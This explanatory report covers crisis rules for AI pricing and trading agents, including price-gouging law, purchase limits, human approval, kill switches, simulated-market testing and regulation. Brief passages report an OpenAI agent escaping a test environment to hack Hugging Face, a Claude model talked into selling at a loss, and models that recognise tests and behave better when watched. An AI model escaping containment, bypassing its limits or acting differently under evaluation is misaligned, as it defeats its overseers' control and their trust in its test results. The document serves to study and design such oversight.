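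New York's price-gouging law applies during an "abnormal disruption of the market". The National Law Review's *New York Attorney General Announces Proposed Rules Targeting Price Gouging* quotes the definition, which includes market changes caused by "stress of weather", power failures, strikes and war. A seller may therefore have to recognise a disruption before any official announces one. A person can usually tell a blizzard from ordinary snow, but a pricing program needs a numerical threshold, such as 30 centimetres of snow or a power cut in a tenth of nearby homes.

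Waiting for a person to declare a crisis takes time. After an attack in London in 2017, Uber took 42 minutes from the first emergency call to switch off surge pricing nearby. Data on ride requests arrive sooner, but a jump in requests looks much the same after a concert as after an attack. A reasonable compromise is to let the data trigger a short precaution and have a person decide whether there is an emergency. If requests quadruple with no event scheduled nearby, the agent could freeze fares for 30 minutes and alert the staff on duty. If nobody confirms an emergency, surge pricing resumes and the company has lost half an hour of higher fares.

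### From a legal text to a price ceiling

California forbids sellers of essential goods to charge over 10% more than they did just before an emergency proclamation. A seller may exceed that limit if it can prove that extra costs caused the increase, but only up to 10% above the sum of its new cost and usual markup. Someone who did not sell the product before the emergency may charge up to 50% above cost. New sellers can therefore calculate their limit from their own costs, whereas Cabral and Xu's proposal would hold them to the prices of continuing sellers, who may have sold out.

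The Californian law firm Farella Braun + Martel explains in *What Retailers Need to Know About California's Price-Gouging Laws* that the governor proclaimed a pandemic emergency on 4 March 2020, but an order of 3 April moved the reference date for prices back to 4 February. A pricing agent therefore has to keep a record of its old prices in case officials later choose an earlier baseline. It should also store the invoice behind each increase, since the seller has to prove its costs. The firm advised sellers to be conservative about whether they calculate their markup in dollars or as a percentage, because the choice can change the price ceiling a good deal.

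New York's law bans "unconscionably excessive" prices and leaves courts to decide which prices qualify. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, a court may consider whether the excess is extreme and whether the seller used unfair leverage. Evidence can include a "gross disparity" with what the same seller charged just before the disruption. *Understanding New York's New Price-Gouging Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general finalised six rules to clarify the law on 28 January 2026 and proposed another. The office's proposals over the years have included a presumption that a 10% increase is a gross disparity, though The National Law Review notes that a smaller increase could still break the law. A developer who caps an agent's price increases at 10% in New York will therefore probably comply with the law, but can't be certain.

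Uber's 2014 agreement with New York's attorney general turned this vague standard into a formula. During an emergency, the surge multiplier could not exceed the fourth-highest daily peak of the previous 60 days, according to City A.M.'s *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general*. VentureBeat's *Under legal pressure Uber moves to cap its prices during emergencies* adds that the comparison uses days without emergencies. If the top four peaks were 4.5, 4, 3.2 and 2.8 times the standard fare, the cap would be 2.8. The agreement took effect immediately and ran for three years, according to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*.

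The cap was 2.8 times the standard fare in New York's blizzard of January 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber, learning from Sandy, caps surge pricing during blizzard*. In a later snowstorm it was 3.5 for the cheaper UberX service and 2.8 for Uber Black, according to Digital Trends. An UberX trip that normally cost $20 could then cost $70, whereas a 10% limit on increases would have allowed $22. The formula is generous because it starts from the peaks of ordinary trade, so a service that often surges gets a high cap. It would have made little difference in Sydney in 2014, where fares reportedly reached four times their earlier level. Leaving out three days removes isolated peaks such as New Year's Eve and makes the cap harder to manipulate, since Uber would need four days of high fares to raise it.

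### A $10 mask

Suppose Paula buys masks for $6 and sells them online for $10. An emergency begins, and her supplier's price rises by $3. If her pricing agent may add the extra cost and 10% of her old selling price, the most it can charge is $10 + $3 + $1 = $14.

California's formula adds the usual $4 markup to the new cost of $9 and allows 10% more, so the ceiling is $14.30. If Paula counts her markup as a percentage of cost, it is two-thirds, so the cost and markup come to $15 and the ceiling is $16.50. The $14 rule is the simplest and the least likely to get her into trouble. It still lets her earn $5 a mask instead of $4, so she has a reason to order more.

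But the ceiling does little to make the stock last. Normally, 50 customers a day buy two masks each. Now 100 customers a day want three each, so demand has risen from 100 masks a day to 300. Paula has 600 masks, and the next delivery is six days away. By then, 600 customers will have visited her shop.

| Limit per customer | Masks sold a day | Days the stock lasts | Customers who get masks |
|---|---|---|---|
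| None | 300 | 2 | 200 |
| Two | 200 | 3 | 300 |
| One | 100 | 6 | 600 |

The higher price would also discourage some purchases. If each 1% price rise cuts purchases by about 0.5%, as in the earlier bottled water example, a price of $14 would reduce demand from 300 masks a day to about 254, and the stock would run out early on the third day. Paula would have to charge about $90 to make the stock last six days through price alone.

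An agent can set a purchase limit by dividing the stock by the number of customers it expects before the next delivery. It should repeat the calculation every day, because deliveries can be late. If a delivery comes three days late and 900 people want 600 masks, even a limit of one each will leave 300 people without a mask. A limit of one also treats a person living alone and a family of five the same, and it fails if customers can come back under another name.

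### Duties to keep serving

A price ceiling doesn't oblige anyone to sell. Paula could hold back her 600 masks until the emergency ended and then sell them for more, so a specification for essential goods should also require the agent to keep selling what it has.

Market makers have long had duties of this kind. American regulators banned one-cent stub quotes within months of the crash of May 2010. For most of the day, a market maker's bid for a large company's shares must now be within 8% of the best bid in the market. This keeps a market maker from bidding a cent while others bid $40, but the minimum allowed bid falls with the market. If the best bid drops to $20, a market maker may bid $18.40.

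Under European Union rules in force since 2018, a market maker's duty to quote prices depends on market conditions. A firm with a market-making agreement must offer both to buy and to sell for at least half of the trading day. Exchanges must offer extra rewards for quoting widely traded shares when the market is under stress. The duty lapses only in exceptional circumstances, such as war, a cyber-attack or extreme volatility across most of the market. In most of these cases the exchange, rather than the market maker, announces when the exception begins, so a firm can't excuse itself simply because trading has become unprofitable.

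A duty to keep trading also needs a limit, or prudent firms will refuse to accept it. A market maker might promise to buy up to 50,000 shares a day near the market price and be free to stop after that. Other traders would then know how much support they could count on, which is more useful than a promise to quote with no stated size.

### When a person has to decide

Many proposals for controlling agents rely on human approval, but FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that Breeden thinks a person cannot realistically approve everything an agent does.

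Asking a person for approval works less well in a crisis, because the requests all arrive at once. Suppose a retailer sells 10,000 products and its agent asks for approval whenever a product's daily demand triples. On a normal day, that happens to ten products by chance. At five minutes each, one employee can answer the requests in under an hour. In an emergency, it happens to 2,000 products on the same day, and answering takes about 167 hours. The agent could group its requests, so that one decision covers all bottled water. It also needs a default for when nobody replies, such as keeping the last approved price and continuing to sell.

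The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the world's financial regulators, lists 12 non-binding practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms in its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Four concern how a firm governs its use of AI, and six concern how it manages each application, from assessing the risks to human oversight. The last two cover cyber risks and outside suppliers.

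The practice on oversight distinguishes between having a person approve every decision, which suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed, and having a person step in only when necessary, such as when the AI's confidence is low. For highly autonomous agents, people may instead set the boundaries and decide how much freedom the agent has. The draft suggests that firms list the actions an agent may never take and those that need approval, require one or two people to approve payments above a certain value, and define what triggers a change from one form of oversight to another. It describes a kill switch that can either hand work over to human staff gradually or shut the agent down completely, so a firm could stop an agent from setting prices but let it keep filling orders.

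The board published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the board asks each firm to set its own clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. It also drops the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

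Approval can also become a formality, as it did for the Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of warnings with one click. The Financial Stability Board draft recommends investigating cases where people consistently approve whatever an agent proposes. People are more likely to think before answering if a firm asks for their approval less often and shows them the total value of an order first.

### Limits, objectives and principles

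A developer can put crisis rules in separate code, in the agent's objective, or in written principles that a language model interprets.

Limits in separate code work best when the designer can state the forbidden result exactly. Paula's agent can't charge more than $14, whatever its model predicts about the market. These limits usually fail in cases the designer did not foresee. If the ceiling covers only the price of the mask, an agent that maximises profit might add a $6 handling fee or sell masks only with a $30 first-aid kit. The agent must also be unable to change or bypass the limit. The Express Tribune reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published that November, cites recent incidents as further evidence of how hard it is to control agents,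 individually and in groups.

The second approach changes the agent's objective function, the formula it tries to maximise. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 1 April 2026, Breeden described work by the Bank of England and its international partners on simulating AI traders that act alike. She wrote that this work could also explore "how agents' objective functions should best take account of public policy objectives", but she did not propose a rule.

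A simple model shows the appeal. A program has to sell *Q* contracts and chooses a speed of *v* contracts a minute. Selling faster lowers the price of each contract by *av*, where *a* is larger in a thinner market. Selling more slowly leaves the average contract waiting *Q*/(2*v*) minutes, and each minute costs *b* in risk. The cost per contract is

*av* + *bQ*/(2*v*),

which is lowest when *v* = √(*bQ*/(2*a*)).

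A lower price also hurts other people who need to sell, so a designer might multiply the first term by 1 + *w*. The best speed then becomes √(*bQ*/(2*a*(1 + *w*))). If *w* is 3, the program sells half as fast, and the cost to its owner rises by 25%. If buyers disappear and *a* grows 100-fold, the program automatically slows to a tenth of its earlier speed, so nobody has to declare a crisis first.

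This works only if the program measures *a* correctly. If it assumes that heavy trading means a deep market, as the mutual fund's program in effect did in May 2010, it will trade faster in a panic. An agent rewarded for supplying liquidity might post thousands of bids at prices where nobody would sell, much as market makers once did with one-cent bids. The weight *w* also doesn't guarantee good conduct, because a large enough private gain will outweigh it. Firms also have little reason to accept a 25% higher cost for the benefit of strangers unless their competitors must do the same.

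Written principles are most useful in cases nobody listed in advance. Suppose a care home asks Paula's agent for 50 masks when the purchase limit is one. A language model instructed to give priority to people at high risk can infer that the home should get them. New York's ban on "unconscionably excessive" prices also depends on judgement. But the agent has to answer at once with only the customer's account, whereas a court hears both sides and can take months.

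The typical failure of this approach is inconsistency. Staff at Anthropic's office talked an earlier Claude model into selling goods at a loss, and GPT-4's answers about a price rise after a snowstorm changed with the political outlook in its instructions. Updating the model can also change how it interprets the same text. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board tells firms to consider how much human oversight a supplier provides when it updates a model. A developer could go further and refuse updates while the fallback mode is active.

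| Event | Limits in separate code | Public goal in the objective | Written principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last rival raises its price to $60 | Price stops at $14 | Price depends on the weight | Price probably stays low |
| Paula's cost rises another $6 and nobody updates the ceiling | Agent sells at a loss or stops | Price rises with cost | Price rises with cost |
| A care home asks for 50 masks | Agent refuses | Agent sells if the objective counts the home's need | Agent probably sells |
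| A reseller poses as a care home | Agent refuses | Agent treats it like the care home | Agent may sell |

Since the approaches fail in different cases, a developer can combine them, with the limits in code overriding the others. Paula could keep the ceiling and the purchase limit in code and set aside 60 masks that the language model may sell as exceptions. The care home would get its 50. If the reseller asked first, it could get at most 60, and the other customers would still have 540.

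### How a fallback mode can do harm

Stopping is often the safest fallback for the firm, but it can hurt customers most. If an online pharmacy's agent loses its cost data and closes the shop, it makes no pricing mistakes, but people run out of medicine. Keeping the last approved prices and a purchase limit would serve them better, even if the pharmacy loses money on some sales. A trading agent can usually stop with less harm, provided it can still supply collateral for existing loans. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, agents that stopped trading and kept their shares when they reached a loss limit did far less damage than agents that sold at the same limit.

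People can also exploit a trigger they know about. Wang and Saxena's most sensitive freeze takes effect after the price falls by probably about 20 cents within a minute. In their calm market, selling 500 shares, worth $50,000, would be enough to set off the freeze and keep hundreds of agents from placing orders for ten minutes. A secret trigger is harder to exploit, but customers and regulators can't check that it is reasonable. One compromise is to publish the rule and a range for the threshold, and draw the exact number at random each day.

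Sellers can exploit a price baseline too. Forecasters often warn of a hurricane days before a governor proclaims an emergency, which gives a seller time to double its price first and add 10% later. California's law removes this advantage by letting the proclamation set an earlier reference date. Purchase limits have a related problem, because if Paula announces on Monday that a limit of one starts on Tuesday, many people will stock up on Monday. The agent should therefore apply the limit without notice.

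Some false alarms cost much less than others. If Paula's purchase limit took effect on a normal day, her 50 customers would buy one mask each instead of two, and she would lose at most $200 of profit. Missing a real emergency would leave up to 400 people without masks. A sensitive trigger therefore makes sense for the purchase limit. Closing the shop should require much stronger evidence, because it leaves everyone without masks whether or not the alarm is real.

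Agents with identical fallback modes can all react at once. Suppose ten market makers will each buy 20,000 shares for every 1% fall, and loss-limited programs will together sell 20,000. In the earlier feedback model, *k* is 20,000/200,000, or 0.1. If all ten market makers stop buying after a 3% fall, nothing limits the fall until bargain hunters arrive. If five stop at 3% and the others at 5%, *k* rises only to 0.2 at first, and the fall may end before the second group stops buying.

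If a regulator required every firm to use the same fallback mode, even a good one, the firms would all stop trading at the same point. Letting each firm choose a stopping point between 3% and 5% might not help, because each would want to leave before the others and so would choose 3%. The exchange would have to assign the stopping points, perhaps by lot, and change them from time to time so that the same firms did not always bear the largest losses.

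### Returning to normal

An expiry date helps prevent a limit or price from staying in place too long, as Citigroup's loosened limit and the $9,000 electricity price in Texas both did. California's limits lapse unless an official extends them. Uber's cap in the later New York snowstorm began at 8 a.m. on a Saturday, and Digital Trends reported that it was to last until the mayor declared the snow emergency over.

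However, the legal emergency may end before a pricing agent can safely return to normal pricing. If the price limit on masks lapses after 30 days while rivals are still out of stock, an agent that follows the lowest remaining price could jump from $14 to $60 overnight. It is safer to keep the agent in its fallback mode until the proclamation has ended and demand has settled. The agent also needs a lower demand threshold for leaving that mode than for entering it, or it will switch back and forth whenever demand hovers near the threshold. It might enter at three times normal demand and leave only after demand has stayed below one and a half times normal for a week.

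Paula's agent should measure demand by counting the people who come and asking them how many masks they want. It must not use sales, because the purchase limit changes them. With a limit of one, Paula's 100 customers a day buy 100 masks, as many as she sold before the emergency. An agent that looked only at sales would conclude on the first day that the crisis was over, lift the limit and sell out. The Texas pricing formula made much the same error when it counted customers' loss of power as a fall in demand.

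Trading agents have to avoid restarting together. If 400 agents resumed at the same moment after a freeze and each sold 300 shares, a $100 share in Wang and Saxena's simulated market would fall by $48, even in calm conditions. If the agents restarted one by one over 20 minutes, they would sell 100 shares a second on average, and the price would need to fall only about $1.25 for other traders to buy all the shares.

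## How can an agent's crisis conduct be tested beforehand?

Before relying on a crisis specification, a developer needs to know that the agent follows it and that its rules help. The developer can replay a past crisis, put the agent in a simulated market, or run it on a small scale in the real one. A live trial is the most realistic test, but it rarely includes a crisis.

### Replaying a past crisis

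A replay is a backtest that uses the recorded prices and news of a real crisis. It works well for checking simple triggers. If a fallback mode is set to start when a price falls 3% within five minutes, testers can use ten years of recorded prices to check how often the mode would have started on days when nothing was wrong, and how late it would have started in real crashes.

Like any backtest, a replay can't show how the market would have responded to the agent. At the worst moment on 6 May 2010, standing orders to buy E-minis came to fewer than 1,050 contracts. An agent trying to sell 5,000 would have run out of buyers, but in a simple replay it sells them all at the recorded price. A better replay fills the agent's orders from the recorded standing orders, so it sells about 1,050 and has to wait to sell the rest. Even then, the other traders do exactly what they did in 2010, without reacting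 to the extra selling. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *CrashGym* that historical data lack the outcomes of actions that nobody took.

Shops have the same problem. A replay of March 2020 would show what Paula's agent would have charged for masks each day, but not how many people would have bought them at those prices or whether rivals' repricing tools would have followed them.

A language model may also recall the event from its training data, as Gemini did with the false Associated Press tweet of 2013. The developer can change the names and dates, rescale the prices, and compare the agent's decisions with those it makes on the original version. If they match, recall probably has little effect on the decisions. The developer can also use a crisis that happened after the model's training data ends, but there are few of these, and the next version of the model may have been trained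 on accounts of them.

### Simulated markets

In a simulated market the other traders are programs too, so they can react to the agent. The results depend heavily on how the designer models those traders. For example, the largest crash in Wang and Saxena's simulations became nearly twice as deep when they halved the number of value traders. A developer should therefore first check that the market without the agent produces falls and recoveries like those on record, then repeat each test under a range of assumptions about the other traders.

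CrashGym is a simulated market built to measure decisions in a crash. The language model in it acts more like an official than a trader. It chooses one of two rescue measures shortly before a crash and does not trade. Each episode has 96 steps and one asset, which is worth 10,000 ticks throughout (a tick is the smallest possible price change).

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A market maker posts bids at 40 prices and offers at 40 more |
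| 1 | A trader buys 160 to 240 lots, mostly with borrowed money |
| 4 | The rescue measure takes effect |
| 8 | An outside account sells 160 to 240 lots at once |
| 9 onwards | Forced sales begin if the borrower's equity is too low |

The market maker offers to trade 400 lots at each price during steps 1 to 7, but only 24 to 56 lots from step 8. Liquidity therefore drops by at least 86% when the shock hits, whatever the agent has chosen. The shock also moves the centre of the market maker's prices down by 40*x*/*D* ticks, where *x* is the number of lots sold and *D* is the number the ten best bids could absorb at step 0. With CrashGym's values, the shift is 11 to 40 ticks, or 0.1% to 0.4% of the price.

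Two mechanisms can then deepen the fall. In some of the simulated markets, the market maker withdraws as stress rises, multiplying the amount it offers at each price by

1 − *βσ*/*κ*,

but never by less than a quarter. Here *σ* is the fall since the shock plus the size of the latest price move, *κ* sets how much stress the market maker tolerates, and *β* is the strength of the reaction. If *β* is 0.5 and *κ* is 20 ticks, a price that has settled 20 ticks down halves the amount on offer. In some markets, the borrower also has to sell a fixed fraction of its holdings whenever its equity drops below a set share of their value, between 3% and 7%. The software checks this at every step, so forced sales can repeat.

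The first rescue measure makes the borrower sell half its holdings at step 4, while the market is still deep. The second posts a bid for 40 lots at the best price in every step from then on. Which measure is better depends on the market. Lu and colleagues created 24 markets, of which six had neither forced sales nor withdrawal, six had only forced sales, six had only withdrawal and six had both.

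### Did trying things out first help?

Before choosing, the agent sees a summary of the market without a shock and a description of the possible mechanisms. In some conditions it can also run experiments on a laboratory copy of the market. One experiment compares eight crashes in which the borrower sells early with eight otherwise identical crashes in which it doesn't. Another makes the same comparison for the standing bid, and a third compares a crash with itself, as a check. The agent can request up to eight experiments, but repeating one returns the same result.

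The simulator then runs both rescue measures on new crashes, using the same random numbers for each. It scores them by how far and how long the price stays below its pre-shock level, plus trading fees. The agent's "regret" is the difference between the score of the measure it chose and that of the better one.

Wang and Saxena's main results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models they tested as a trader. It made 48 decisions in each condition, two for each market.

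| What Luna had to go on | Average regret | Best choices out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 8.9 | 30 |
| Uninformative results from a different market | 6.5 | 33 |
| Experiments in a full copy | 3.8 | 37 |
| Experiments in a simplified copy | 2.7 | 44 |

Experiments in the full copy cut regret by 57%. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from 1.0 to 9.5, so the benefit is probably real but could be small. Under a stricter check, chance alone would produce a difference this large in either direction about 7.5% of the time.

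The reason the experiments helped is less clear. The second row of the table shows a placebo, in which every experiment returned the same crash statistics from another market, with the measured benefit set to zero. The placebo produced nearly half the improvement, and its results were not statistically distinguishable from either the description's or the real experiments'. Luna may have gained partly from seeing any crash data.

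Two other versions of GPT-5.6 were meant to provide a comparison, but they completed fewer than half of their decisions because of technical failures and empty replies. In an earlier exploratory run, regret fell for all four models tested. GPT-5.6 Terra's fell the most, from 19.9 to 3.6.

Always choosing the measure with the higher laboratory score worked better than using the models. On the markets from the exploratory run, this rule was right 46 or 47 times out of 48, depending on the copy, while Luna was right 39 and 43 times. The comparison favored the rule because it used complete scores, while the models were given summaries that were harder to compare. Still, a firm with a good simulator might not need a language model to read the results.

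The amounts at stake were also tiny. One unit of regret is equivalent to a price half a tick lower for one step, so Luna's improvement of 5.1 units is worth about 0.03 ticks on average over the rest of the episode, for an asset worth 10,000. Lu and colleagues did not convert the units to money, and they tested only one type of crash, in which the asset's underlying value did not change.

CrashGym's method is more useful for testing trading agents than its results. A developer could put a trading agent in the same market and run each crash several times with identical random numbers, with the agent selling, holding or absent. Comparing the runs would show what each action cost the owner and everyone else, which no replay can do. The experiment also gives developers a reason to check whether a realistic detail matters before putting resources into simulating it. The full copy of the market,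 which let the mix of trading strategies change during the crash, had no clear advantage over the simplified copy, which kept the mix fixed.

### Project Logos

Central banks are building a simulated market to study how language models behave as portfolio managers. The Bank for International Settlements announced the joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on 4 June 2026 (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). Researchers will give the same investment decisions to language models and to managers that follow fixed rules, and will observe how the models interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to limits over time. They also want to find out which conditions make the models act more or less alike.

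The comparison with fixed rules helps show whether language models caused a crash in a market where they trade. If managers following fixed rules produce the same crash, the cause is more likely to be the market's design or limits the managers share. BIS's *Project Logos* poster also lists the aims of examining how the models amplify stress and testing ways to change their behaviour. The project plans to produce a proof of concept and a report, but had published no results by early December 2026.

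Portfolio managers usually make decisions over days or months, so the project may reveal more about slow, widespread selling than about flash crashes. It will also test agents built by researchers, whose instructions and limits may differ from those of firms' own agents.

### Live trials

In a live trial, an agent works in the real market with little money or few products. This can reveal faults that a simulator leaves out, such as late data or a badly installed update. For example, testing Knight Capital's new code in a simulated market would not have revealed that a technician had failed to install it on one server.

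A small trial is unlikely to coincide with a crisis. If a serious crisis comes once every two years on average, a three-month trial has a 12% chance of including one. The small scale that makes the trial safe also hides the agent's effect on prices. An agent allowed to sell only 100 shares will find buyers at almost any time, which reveals little about what happens when it has 100,000 to sell.

A firm can partly test how an agent will behave in a crisis by running it on live data while separate software records its orders without sending them. This costs little, so the test can run for years and will eventually include a crisis. The firm can also stage drills, for example by cutting off a price feed or pressing the kill switch on a quiet afternoon. Drills test the staff as well as the software, which matters because staff at Knight and Citigroup handled their incidents poorly.

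### What European and British rules require

RTS 6, the European and British standards that require a kill switch, also cover testing. The full text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017), requires a firm to have a testing method before it deploys or substantially updates an algorithm. The method must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it "continues to work effectively in stressed market conditions". Firms must run these tests on systems separate from those they trade with. Before the algorithm goes live, they must also limit its positions, the number of securities it trades and the number of exchanges it uses.

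RTS 6 requires a firm to test its systems once a year with twice the highest number of messages, and with twice the highest trading volume, that it handled in the previous six months. These capacity tests are the only ones the rule defines precisely, and it sets no pass mark for behaviour under stress.

Testing at twice the recent peak may not be enough. During the 12 minutes of turmoil in the US Treasury market in October 2014, trading volume was six to ten times its usual level. A firm whose peak over the previous six months was twice normal volume would have tested its systems at only four times normal. The text also doesn't define the interval for measuring the peak, so a firm could test at twice the volume of its busiest day without testing the rate it reached in its busiest minute.

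Lack of capacity did not cause the failures at Knight or Citigroup either. Knight's router handled millions of trades in under an hour, so it might have passed a volume test easily. But the yearly exercise must also cover a firm's controls, including a limit on repeated executions that disables an algorithm until a member of staff turns it back on. Such a limit could have stopped Knight's router.

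The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains how it interprets the rules in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing notes that RTS 6 does not specifically address AI, but recommends that firms consider their use of AI in the yearly review. It suggests retesting after a firm retrains a machine-learning component or replaces a supplier or data feed. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, ten successive 2% increases to a selling threshold, each seemingly too small to need a test, raise it by 22%.

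A firm that buys its algorithm remains responsible for testing it. This is awkward for firms that use language models, because the supplier can change a model without changing its name.

Firms that are required to test their trading algorithms don't always test them well. In August 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a review of ten firms that trade with their own money. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that most of them understood their obligations well, but compliance varied a lot and there were weaknesses in testing and deployment. Shops seem to have no similar duty to test pricing agents.

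### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a developer simulates 1,000 crises and the agent fails in none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*) to the power 1,000. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* crises without a failure is about 3/*n*.

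| Simulated crises | Failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.47% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.03% |

This calculation assumes the crises are independent. If the 1,000 runs are 100 small variations on each of ten scenarios, an agent that handles one variation of a scenario will probably handle the other 99. In the worst case, the developer has only ten independent results, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 26%. Lu and colleagues allowed for this by using their 24 markets, rather than the 48 decisions, as the units in their statistical analysis.

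The simulated crises also have to resemble real ones. Suppose 90% of real crises are like those in the test, and the other 10% are of a kind the developer didn't think of. The test doesn't cover the second group, so the agent might fail in all of them. Its overall failure rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 0.3% + 10%, or about 10.3%. A million more simulations of the familiar kind would lower that only to about 10%. After the first thousand or so runs, adding a new kind of crisis is usually more useful than repeating an old one.

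Reusing scenarios can also make the calculation unreliable. If an agent fails 20 of 1,000 crises and the developer adjusts it until it passes all 1,000, the final score shows that the adjustments worked on those 20, but the agent may still fail new crises at almost the same rate as before. Lu and colleagues therefore fixed their main analysis in advance and ran it on markets they had not examined before.

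Testers can also use a second program to search for failures by varying the size of the shock, the news and the rivals' prices until the agent does something wrong. This finds faults much faster than random sampling, but it doesn't produce a failure rate, because the search picks unusually difficult cases.

### When a model suspects a test

The calculation above also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in a real crisis. A fixed-rule program does if it receives the same inputs. A language model may suspect a test, as Claude Fable 5 sometimes did, because the market is too tidy, the company doesn't exist or the inbox contains only one supplier.

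A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better or worse than it would with real customers. It might be more careful than usual because it expects someone to grade its decisions. Or it might treat a simulated shop as a game and charge prices it would never charge real customers, which may have happened in the vending-machine tests. Unusual caution during a test is the more dangerous of the two, because it leads a firm to trust an agent that it shouldn't.

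Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. If it gets through 1,000 simulated crises without a failure, only about 100 of them are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper limit on its failure rate in those conditions rises from 0.3% to 3%. The developer can't tell which tests the model recognised, or whether it recognised 90% of them or 99%.

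A developer can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by presenting the same crisis twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. If the model sells in 5% of cases in the first version and 40% in the second, the developer should distrust all its test results. Similar behaviour in both versions is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model may have recognised both as tests. Running the agent in the background on live data is better, since nearly everything it sees is real.

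Limits in separate code avoid this difficulty because their test results don't depend on what a model suspects. To test Paula's $14 ceiling, a developer can replace the language model with a simple script that tries to charge $15, $1,000 or a negative price, adds a handling fee, or sends 10,000 price changes a second. The developer then checks whether the ceiling held.

### Passing alone and failing in a crowd

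An agent can pass every test when tested alone and still help cause a crash when many agents like it are trading. Suppose each agent sells 300 shares for every 1% the price falls, in a market that can absorb 25,000 before the price falls another 1%. In the feedback model used earlier, one agent gives a *k* of 0.012, which makes a fall about 1% deeper than it would have been, and no test would pick that up. With 42 such agents, *k* is about 0.5 and any fall becomes about twice as deep, while with 84, *k* exceeds one and the fall keeps growing.

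Agents that aren't copies of one another can also sell together if they share common data or have similar loss limits. A developer can simulate 84 copies of its own agent but rarely has access to its rivals' agents. A regulator or an exchange could run all the firms' agents in one simulated market. Firms would connect their agents and let them respond to simulated prices, without handing over their code. Some would still object that rivals or officials might work out their strategies from their agents' orders.

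### The British debate over AI stress tests

Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run "AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. In its reply of 1 April 2026, the Bank of England agreed that stress tests were valuable but rejected the committee's view that it was taking a "wait and see" approach. It described its existing work on scenarios and simulations but did not commit to a separate AI-specific test.

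The phrase "AI stress test" covers several exercises, most of which don't involve trading agents. In March, Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that the Bank would examine an AI shock to the economy, with job losses and a possible surge in loan defaults. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes a test of cyber-attacks and disrupted services planned for 2027.

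| Exercise | Role of AI | Tests how agents trade? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic scenarios, 2026 | Causes job losses and defaults | No |
| Cyber and operational resilience test, 2027 | Disrupts banks' services | No |
| System-wide exercise on private markets, 2025–27 | AI companies lose value in a recession | No |
| Project Logos | Manages simulated portfolios | Yes, but not firms' own agents |

The system-wide exercise comes closest to the kind of test needed for many agents acting at once. A Bank of England *System-wide exploratory scenario* examines how banks and other financial firms would respond to the same shock and whether their combined responses would make it worse, whereas an ordinary stress test checks whether each bank could survive a shock. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches the scenario phase of the private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) reports that the current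 exercise, the second so far, uses a severe recession lasting five years.

The Bank of England's next stress test may be about AI. On 21 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that turmoil caused by AI was among the options under discussion, citing unnamed sources, one of whom said the Bank had made no decision. Claims Journal republished the story as *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

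A system-wide exercise on trading agents would need a different design. A bank's staff can say how they would respond to a five-year recession, but they can only guess what a language model would do in the four minutes after a headline. Testers would learn more by giving the scenario to the agents themselves, adding up their orders, calculating the new price and sending it back to them for the next round.

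Few British financial firms use broadly autonomous agents so far, so an exercise now would have little to test. That is a reason to wait, but these exercises are slow. The current one began in December 2025 and should end in 2027. If the next starts after that and takes as long, its results may not appear until 2028 or 2029, when firms could be using far more agents. The Bank could start sooner with a small trial involving a few volunteer firms.

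### What a test report should contain

A useful test report lets someone who did not build the agent judge whether to rely on it. It must identify exactly what the developer tested, including the model's version and instructions, because a change to either can change the results. It should also define failure before giving the results, or the developer can decide afterwards that an embarrassing outcome doesn't count.

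| | Paula's pricing agent | An agent that trades shares |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Charging more than $14, or refusing to sell masks it has | Passing its loss limit, or trading after a stop order |
| Effect on others | Customers who leave without a mask | Extra fall in the price with 1, 100 and 400 copies |
| Effect on the owner | Profit compared with fixed rules | Result compared with holding the shares |
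| Crises to include | A late delivery, rivals selling out, a doubling of costs | A brief crash, a lasting decline, a false headline with the names changed |
| Faults to include | Missing cost data, a reseller posing as a care home | A frozen price feed, a trading halt, no reply from staff |
| False alarms | Days a year with an unnecessary purchase limit | Unnecessary stops per month |

For example, Paula's developer might simulate 300 independent shortages. If the agent never charges more than the $14 ceiling, its failure rate on that rule is below 1% in shortages of that kind. If the masks run out before the next delivery in 21 of the 300, the stockout rate is 7%, with a 95% interval of about 4.6% to 10.5%. The ceiling then needs no repair, but the agent should probably set its purchase limits as though each delivery will come a few days late.

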